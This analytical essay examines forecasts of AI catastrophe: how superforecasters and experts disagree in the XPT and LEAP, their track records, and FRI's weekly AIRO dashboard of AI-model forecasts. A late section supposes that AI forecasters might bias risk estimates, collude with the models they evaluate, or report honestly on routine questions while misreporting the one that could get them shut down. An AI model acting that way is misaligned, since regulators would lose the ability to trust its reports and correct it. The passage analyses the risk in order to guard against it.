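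Differences at each step of an argument can multiply into a gap as large as the one between the two groups. Suppose extinction requires five steps, and two people estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If one gives every step 25% and the other gives every step 75%, their totals are 0.1% and 24%. Those totals are close to the two groups' starting medians, although the two people differ only by a factor of three on each step. Evidence about one step would leave most of the gap.

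Counting the required steps supports the sceptics only if disaster, rather than safety, depends on many things happening. The sceptics' summary leaves out the argument that if safety requires developers to solve alignment, governments to cooperate and every company to be careful, each added requirement makes survival less likely.

Commenters on FRI's summary disagreed about who has to prove their case. One thought the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments simply because it was predicting a break with history, which requires an explanation. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument. The second commenter added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people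 in history.

The sceptics' resistance can reasonably count as evidence, but it would be stronger evidence if they had a track record on similar questions. Several concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation in the XPT between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Unfamiliar theories about AI can't fully explain the disagreement, because the experts also gave extinction from nuclear war, which requires no new technology, about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did.

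### How fast the world changes

Many sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. They expected powerful AI to need physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones, and thought a long tail of tasks would still require people. They also expected society to notice early harm and respond. The concerned group expected rapid progress to continue and competition to make developers careless.

Most of the disagreement between concerned participants and sceptics about this century must concern what happens after AI transforms the economy, because their forecasts stay far apart even when both assume fast AI progress. In 2023, FRI asked them about a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070. The median concerned participant gave such growth a 43% chance and the median sceptic gave it 2%. If it happened, their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 would be 26% and 0.5%, with the sceptics'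 forecast five times as high as it was without that assumption.

A change in wording may explain the larger apparent effect in a survey after the XPT. Hadshar reports that superforecasters raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, while experts went from 2% to 6%. But the survey asked for the chance of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it, and 1% and 6% are exactly the medians that the two groups had given for extinction from any cause. Some participants may therefore have answered a broader question.

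When the deadline was moved to 2200, the medians in that survey were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, so the ratio fell from 6 to 2.3. This fits the thousand-year forecasts, in which the sceptics' level of worry also rose towards the concerned group's over longer periods. The sceptics seem to expect both that powerful AI will arrive later and that it will take longer to lead to disaster.

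### Weak incentives

Karger and colleagues suggest that the XPT's participants held on to their views because they won't face embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. The researchers' main evidence is that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term.

Weak incentives could explain why so few people changed their minds, but not why experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters. A sceptic who says 0.1% is as safe from embarrassment as a worried expert who says 20%. Weak incentives would push the groups apart only in combination with something else, such as colleagues who approve of a particular answer. This is plausible for both groups, because participants trusted their own peers more than they trusted the other group.

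An organiser could test whether incentives contribute to the disagreement by paying a random half of each group for predicting a well-informed reference panel's answers and the other half a flat fee. If the gap between superforecasters and experts were much smaller among those paid for their predictions, incentives might be part of the cause, although some people might just be hiding their beliefs to win the prize.

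### The two groups in LEAP

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far less in LEAP's first surveys in 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe the two groups as largely aligned, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute show that this difference had partly reversed by spring 2026.

| Forecast in 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
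| Average expected level of AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Median year in which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year in which AI can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Median chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |
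| Share of the group expecting AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% |

Among people who answered in both years, the gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17, because superforecasters raised theirs more. Superforecasters were also more likely to expect both a major harm event and a good overall result. These expectations are compatible, since a single accident could kill 50 people without outweighing AI's benefits.

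These results do not show that the disagreement of 2022 has gone away, because the XPT and LEAP differ in who took part and when. The XPT's 32 AI experts had applied to spend months discussing existential risk. According to *Introducing LEAP*, LEAP's experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, and they answer surveys on many aspects of AI. LEAP also has fewer superforecasters, 60 compared with the XPT's 89, and all its participants have seen several more years of AI progress.

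LEAP and the XPT differ even more in their questions than in their participants. LEAP's threshold for a major harm event is 50 deaths, while a catastrophe in the XPT would kill more than 800 million people. LEAP has asked about AI catastrophes on the XPT's scale, but for the slow and rapid progress scenarios, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey gives only the experts' forecasts.

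In 2023, the two sides gave probabilities within two percentage points of each other that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but their final median probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 167. To find out whether that gap has closed, FRI would have to ask LEAP's experts and superforecasters the XPT's extinction question in its original wording, and ask the XPT's participants again.

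## Which group has forecast AI more accurately

FRI can now score some of the XPT's shorter-range questions. Domain experts predicted AI models' capabilities more accurately than superforecasters did on these questions, though both groups underestimated the models. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been too high in some cases and too low in others. FRI has not repeated the XPT's extinction question, and neither group has a track record on extinction.

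### The XPT's first 38 results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published scores for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. These 38 questions had resolved by the middle of that year and covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI expresses differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which lets it combine questions about prices, dates and test scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

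The two groups differed more on AI. FRI gives the probability that each assigned to four outcomes that happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
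| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

A benchmark score can take many values, so these percentages are presumably the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would then average about 50% over many questions, because half the results should beat the median forecast. By that standard, the experts' 24.6% is moderately too low and the superforecasters' 9.7% is far too low.

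The strength of this evidence for the experts depends on how independent the four outcomes were. The experts gave them probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would give odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same advances in language models raised all three benchmark scores, and mathematical reasoning also matters at the Olympiad. If the four outcomes amount to one surprise, the odds are the geometric mean of the ratios, only 2.8 to 1. Both figures probably overstate the experts' advantage, because this comparison doesn't penalise forecasters for expecting results far above the actual ones.

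The experts' lead on AI disappears in the overall scores partly because superforecasters were more accurate on some other questions, including two about climate technology. Both groups were too optimistic on these. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected more change in general, and not only because they knew the subject.

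Individual forecasters in both groups were also less accurate than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have been more accurate than the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

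FRI compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is evidence against the claim that the better forecasters have already sided with one camp, but the test could easily miss a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. If half the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only 0.14, which is within that margin. The scores also combine accuracy on AI with accuracy on hydrogen prices.

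More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Other forecasts of what AI can do

Experts have not always forecast AI progress more accurately than other forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU. Professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress in the contest that began in 2021. They did so again in the follow-up for 2023, but AI experts underestimated it even more. Experts also vary too much for the XPT result to apply to all of them. The XPT's AI experts had volunteered to discuss existential risk for months,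 and such people may expect faster progress than most AI researchers do.

The 2025 AI Digest survey shows how well people who already expected rapid progress forecast AI over one year. Epoch AI describes the survey's 421 respondents as mostly junior people with some AI experience. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

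| Measure | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
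| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one, a much better record than either XPT group had on AI. But their task was easier, because they were forecasting one year ahead and the XPT's participants had made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. The survey had no comparison group of superforecasters. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so even accurate one-year benchmark forecasts are little evidence of who is right about the next decade.

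The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even a current figure, combined with the fastest growth respondents usually assumed, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

LEAP's experts underestimated AI progress on a harder coding test. In late 2025 their median forecast was that AI would solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But the test set had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points, so three more correct answers were enough to move a model from the 2026 forecast to the 2030 one. A reader of the institute's summary also noted that earlier models had each solved one problem but had solved three between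 them, which makes GPT-5.2's five a smaller advance than it appears.

The largest recent surprise was in mathematics. LEAP's experts had given a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by its AI models. Spread evenly over the period, 20% implies only about a 5% chance by that date, so the result is stronger evidence of poor judgement than a solution in 2030 would have been. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave a 5% chance of a solution that calendar year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", but adds that some experts see no anomaly.

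### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score as 43.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Both groups' forecasts were too late, so this result doesn't favour either.

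Forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

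| Novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Subject specialists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and the result depends on about nine successful novices and concerns models from mid-2025. It is still a useful exception to the pattern of underestimation, because the forecasters were predicting what people could do with AI rather than a test score.

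### Checking Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts for LEAP, compares a wider set of people in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past 18 months of progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also reports a personal forecast from 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

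Todd has strong evidence that many forecasters underestimated AI. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

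The ranking of the groups is less certain because they did not all answer the same questions. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same ones, but their forecasts were mostly similar. The researchers answered a survey on another date. Company leaders made statements in interviews and essays, usually without probabilities. Proper scoring rules require a probability, so they cannot be applied to a statement that AI agents will "join the workforce" this year.

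Todd is also lenient with the leaders. The article suggests that readers should have expected anything a leader promised in six months to take between six and 18. A forecast is inaccurate if the event takes three times as long as promised, even if it is more useful than a forecast of 2054. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades predictions by their deadlines and finds that only one of five settled predictions came true, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This method is harsh, however, because it selects the most prominent predictions and treats one that came true a month late the same as one that was completely wrong.

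Todd and FRI also report different scores for AI on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025. Todd gives 53% and FRI gives 33%. On a 15-problem test, these would be eight and five correct answers, so the figures may come from different models. Most forecasters predicted too low a score by either figure.

### What experts got right over 25 years

AI forecasts cover a few years at most. The best evidence on whether expertise helps over decades comes from world politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and of which borders would change.

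Specialists on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply raising the alarm more often. On questions about borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

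The proliferation experts' advantage also lasted. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Over 25 years, specialists ranked such pairs correctly 97% of the time and generalists 89%. A country usually needs years and visible facilities to build a nuclear bomb, so knowing which governments have started is useful for a long time. Border changes depend more on wars and political collapses, which specialists could not predict any better than others.

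The study is small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and every case of nuclear proliferation was in India, Pakistan or North Korea. Participants spent about a minute per country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so they would have had to enter both a 3% risk and a 0.38% risk as zero. The study shows that long-range forecasting expertise can exist, but it can't tell us whether AI experts have it.

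The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat:

| Within | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the experts have the better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed this, giving the experts a Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. The group that gives a catastrophe the lower probability has the better score until the catastrophe happens. The two groups' forecasts for the next century are so similar that knowing which group was more accurate over the first 25 years hardly helps.

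### From capability errors to extinction estimates

It is tempting to argue that superforecasters were too slow on AI and must therefore have put the risk of extinction too low. To see how far that argument goes, split the risk into two parts:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(extinction, if it arrives).

If weaker AI could not cause extinction, the chance of extinction from AI is the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. Suppose a superforecaster puts these at 50% and 1%, for a total of 0.5%, and an expert puts them at 80% and 5%, for a total of 4%. If benchmark results persuade the superforecaster to accept the expert's 80%, the superforecaster's total rises to 0.8%. Even certainty that powerful AI will arrive would raise it only to 1%. In general, correcting the chance of arrival can multiply the total by at most one divided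 by the original chance of arrival.

Even that correction would be small for many sceptics. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 project already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, so raising that chance to 100% would multiply their risk estimates by only 1.11.

Earlier arrival could also matter by leaving less time to prepare and more years in which something could go wrong. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecasts when they assumed AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. But experts tripled theirs, so the ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell only from about 9 to 6, and no benchmark result is direct evidence about the remaining disagreement.

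FRI's work on biology shows how uncertain the step from capability to harm is. In the study with the virology test, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists. AI then reached that level, but when Parry and colleagues asked a different group about a similar, slightly broader event in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, and fell to 0.2% after the group saw the laboratory results. Either the first group had overestimated how much the test mattered or the second had not taken in what AI could already do. The trial gives some support to the first explanation, since AI's success on a written test had not made novices better in the laboratory.

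If the superforecasters underestimated AI progress because they generally expect the world to stay as it is, the same habit may have lowered their estimate of what powerful AI would do. This is a better argument for raising their estimates, and their low estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction are consistent with it. But the habit isn't always a mistake, since it made them more accurate about hydrogen, carbon capture and novices in laboratories. Their errors about AI capabilities are a reason to take higher risk estimates more seriously, but don't show how much to raise the lower ones.

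### How a reader might weight the two groups

Combining the XPT's medians of 3% and 0.38% into one number requires choosing a weight for each group. From equal starting weights, the four AI outcomes would raise the experts' weight to 74% if they count as one surprise and to 98.5% if they count as four. Someone who thinks the laboratory trial is a better guide to real-world harm might give the experts only 25%.

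| Weight on experts | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 74% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 98.5% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

The highest weight is hard to defend because it depends on treating related benchmarks as independent and assuming that skill at forecasting them carries over fully to forecasting extinction. Giving the experts a weight between 50% and 74% seems reasonable and produces a weighted mean of about 2%. At equal weights, switching from one kind of mean to the other changes the result about as much as raising the experts' weight to 74%.

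Weighting the two parts of the forecast separately is better because the evidence for them differs. For the invented pair, giving the expert three times the superforecaster's weight on whether powerful AI arrives makes the chance of arrival 72.5%. With equal weights on whether extinction follows, the chance of extinction given arrival is 3% and the total is 2.2%. Equal weights on both parts would give 2.0%, so the expert's better record on capabilities hardly changes the answer. With the arrival weights unchanged, moving the weights on the second part from 3 to 1 in the superforecaster's favour to 3 to 1 in the expert's would double the total, from 1.5% to 2.9%, and no resolved question yet shows which of those weights is right.

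## Asking AI models for the probabilities

Experts and superforecasters need weeks to answer a long survey, and they still disagree about catastrophe. In September 2026 FRI began asking AI models similar questions every week. It publishes the answers on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO).

### How the outlook works

AIRO uses four models. FRI picks the highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, with only one from each model family. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

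Each week, every model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its key sources. FRI publishes each model's forecasts and uses their unweighted median as the headline figure. With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two.

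The questions cover periods from six months to the rest of the century. A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and it counts as an AI catastrophe if AI was the proximate cause. The models also forecast smaller harms, which can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates to $2.2 million per death. The thresholds for deaths and money are much closer to equivalent here than in the Delphi study.

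AIRO also links risk to AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest ECI score that any model will have in six months, then forecasts the risks if the score is above or below its median. On 10 September the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. (This is a conditional forecast, so the increase need not be an effect of faster progress.)

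### What the models forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the first results with the medians that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Catastrophe by | AI as the cause: AIRO | AI as the cause: LEAP experts | Any cause: AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

LEAP's experts gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The models' figure for 2050 is 4.3 percentage points higher than the experts', and their figure for AI alone is 4 points higher. Subtracting medians is crude, but it suggests that almost all of the gap between the models and the experts comes from their estimates of the risk from AI.

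The models gave a 0.01% probability of an AI catastrophe within 12 months. Their figures for later dates imply an average risk of about 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century.

For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two average 6% and both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. If FRI replaced one of the other three models with one that agreed with Opus 5, the headline median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, even with no new evidence about the world. FRI's selection rule will bring in new models regularly, so anyone following the trend should check whether the group still contains the same models.

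### The record on questions that resolve

The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is that AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. FRI tests them on ForecastBench, the only benchmark that compares them with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of AI models. They mentioned that Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. About nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several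 systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. A test of whether it was exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave p = 0.41, which is no real evidence of a difference.

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on live questions, and hides the professionals' answers so the bots cannot copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

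AI systems also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but calls such contests closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. By November, Alexander counted the cup among the contests in which AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance.

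Live contests are better evidence than backtests, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. Some earlier claims relied on backtests, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, warns that a search tool used in a backtest may return articles written after the outcome.

### An old baseline and a visible price

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions only once, in July 2024. AI developers have kept submitting new systems since then. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

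FRI accepts much of this. It lists the 2024 baseline among its caveats and says the statistical extrapolation needed to compare old forecasts with new ones becomes less reliable over time. It also warns that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

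The old baseline is a good reason to doubt the exact ranking on ForecastBench, but it can't explain the close results at Metaculus, where people and bots forecast the same questions in the same months. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that.

A more serious problem for AIRO is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on questions taken from prediction platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compares 527 entries with that price. It finds 442 significantly less accurate than the price and none clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

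FRI's baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading entries, scored 68.1 on the benchmark's index when given the market price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, and answering 50% every time would have scored 50. No market offers a comparably useful price for a catastrophe by 2100. AIRO's models can search for published human estimates instead, but their forecasts are not independent to the extent that they rely on those estimates. Their median for 2050 is three times as high as that of LEAP's experts, so they evidently did more than copy it.

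A model can improve a forecast without being the best forecaster. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. The gain was larger where fewer people had taken part. But the method uses resolved questions to decide how much weight to give each source, and there are no resolved questions for catastrophe forecasts.

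### From the next quarter to the next century

Most of the questions behind these results resolved within months. A typical one at Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage on such questions is speed. A model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week, such as reading election results in Amharic, and it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical rates. An unprecedented catastrophe has no historical rate to look up, so faster research probably helps much less in forecasting one.

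Most of the record also comes from systems other than AIRO's. Cassi's entry is a specialised pipeline that divides a question into smaller ones and combines several models, while AIRO gives general-purpose models research tools. Alexander estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised forecasters, so this difference may soon matter less than the difference in questions.

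AIRO's factor of 1.42 depends on AI models' skill at conditional forecasting, which is a known weakness. According to Alexander, FRI tested models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition meant. The researchers Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought models were still worse at this than top superforecasters.

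AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Developers' instructions may contribute. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sensible for Tesla deliveries but could mislead a model about a fast-changing field. If AIRO's models underestimate progress too, their own conditional forecasts suggest that their headline risk is too low. A future at their 75th percentile for progress would raise the 0.47% for 2030 to about 0.67%. In the ECI forecast for March 2027, a score well above 176 would be early evidence of this bias.

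### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Averaging several forecasts helps when their errors are independent. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Four models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. At 0.8, even a thousand models would be worth only 1.25.

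Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts about 2100, because the errors can't be observed, but it is probably high. Language models learn from much of the same public text, including the same essays about AI risk, and AIRO's first four models came from only two companies. FRI's rule of one model per family does not prevent this. Some bot makers already look for variety. One entrant in the spring Metaculus contest included xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

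Adding more models can make a forecast worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 Metaculus bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the best ten nearly tied with them. Metaculus had seen a similar pattern in the spring and attributed it to the lower skill of the added bots. For a question about a catastrophe by 2100, an organiser cannot tell which models to leave out.

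### A stake in the answer

An AI model's training may bias its answer. Its developer could lose money if regulators believed the risk was high, and might train it to sound reassuring about AI without meaning to change its forecasts. A developer that wants to appear responsible could bias the model toward higher estimates. A model that had acquired goals of its own might also benefit if people underestimated the danger. AIRO's four figures show no clear sign of any of this, but so few numbers would be unlikely to reveal it.

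The incentive would be stronger if governments acted on the forecasts. Abaluck (2026) proposes this in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. AI evaluators would have read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes, and would forecast dangers such as a biological disaster following a model's release. If the probability became too high, regulators would pause development until it fell.

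Abaluck recognises that the evaluators might collude with the models they assess. His proposed safeguards include using evaluators from different developers and not telling the companies which ones are in use. He would also test the evaluators first on events that happen often, such as model releases and minor security incidents. These tests would expose a poor forecaster but might not expose a dishonest one, because a model could answer ten thousand routine questions honestly, misreport the one that might get it shut down, and still have an excellent record.

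### Tests that do not wait for the outcome

Some errors can be detected without knowing the outcome. An AI catastrophe cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, and the risk by 2100 cannot be lower than the risk by 2050. AIRO's headline figures pass both checks. Its conditional questions allow a stricter check of each model. By the model's own forecast, the ECI score is equally likely to land above or below the median, so the two conditional probabilities must average to the unconditional one. A model that gives 0.47% overall and 0.65% for a high score must give 0.29% for a low score to be consistent.

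Daniel Paleka and co-authors published an automated test of this kind in 2025 and found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate. But coherence is weak evidence that the overall level is right. If every AIRO probability were ten times smaller, they would still pass the same checks.

Weekly reruns can also be used to test for noise. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to at most p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 6% and is rerun about 1,270 times by the end of 2050, that limits the typical weekly change to roughly 0.7 percentage points. If a model's forecast kept jumping by two or three points a week, most of the movement would be noise. Running the same model several times on the same day would measure the noise directly.

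FRI's experiments with the strategy game Freeciv can also test whether a forecast's probability is too high or too low, because researchers can replay the same position many times and count how often something happens. Suppose one model gives an event in the game a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. In 1,000 replays, the first forecast implies about 30 occurrences and the second about four, so the result would almost certainly show which was closer. FRI also uses the game to test conditional and causal forecasts, and Alexander thinks the gaps in skill between these and ordinary forecasts may be similar in the game and in the real world. That is plausible for reasoning about conditions and small probabilities, but programmers wrote all of Freeciv's rules and a model can learn them from earlier games, while there is no comparable record of how a much more capable AI would behave.
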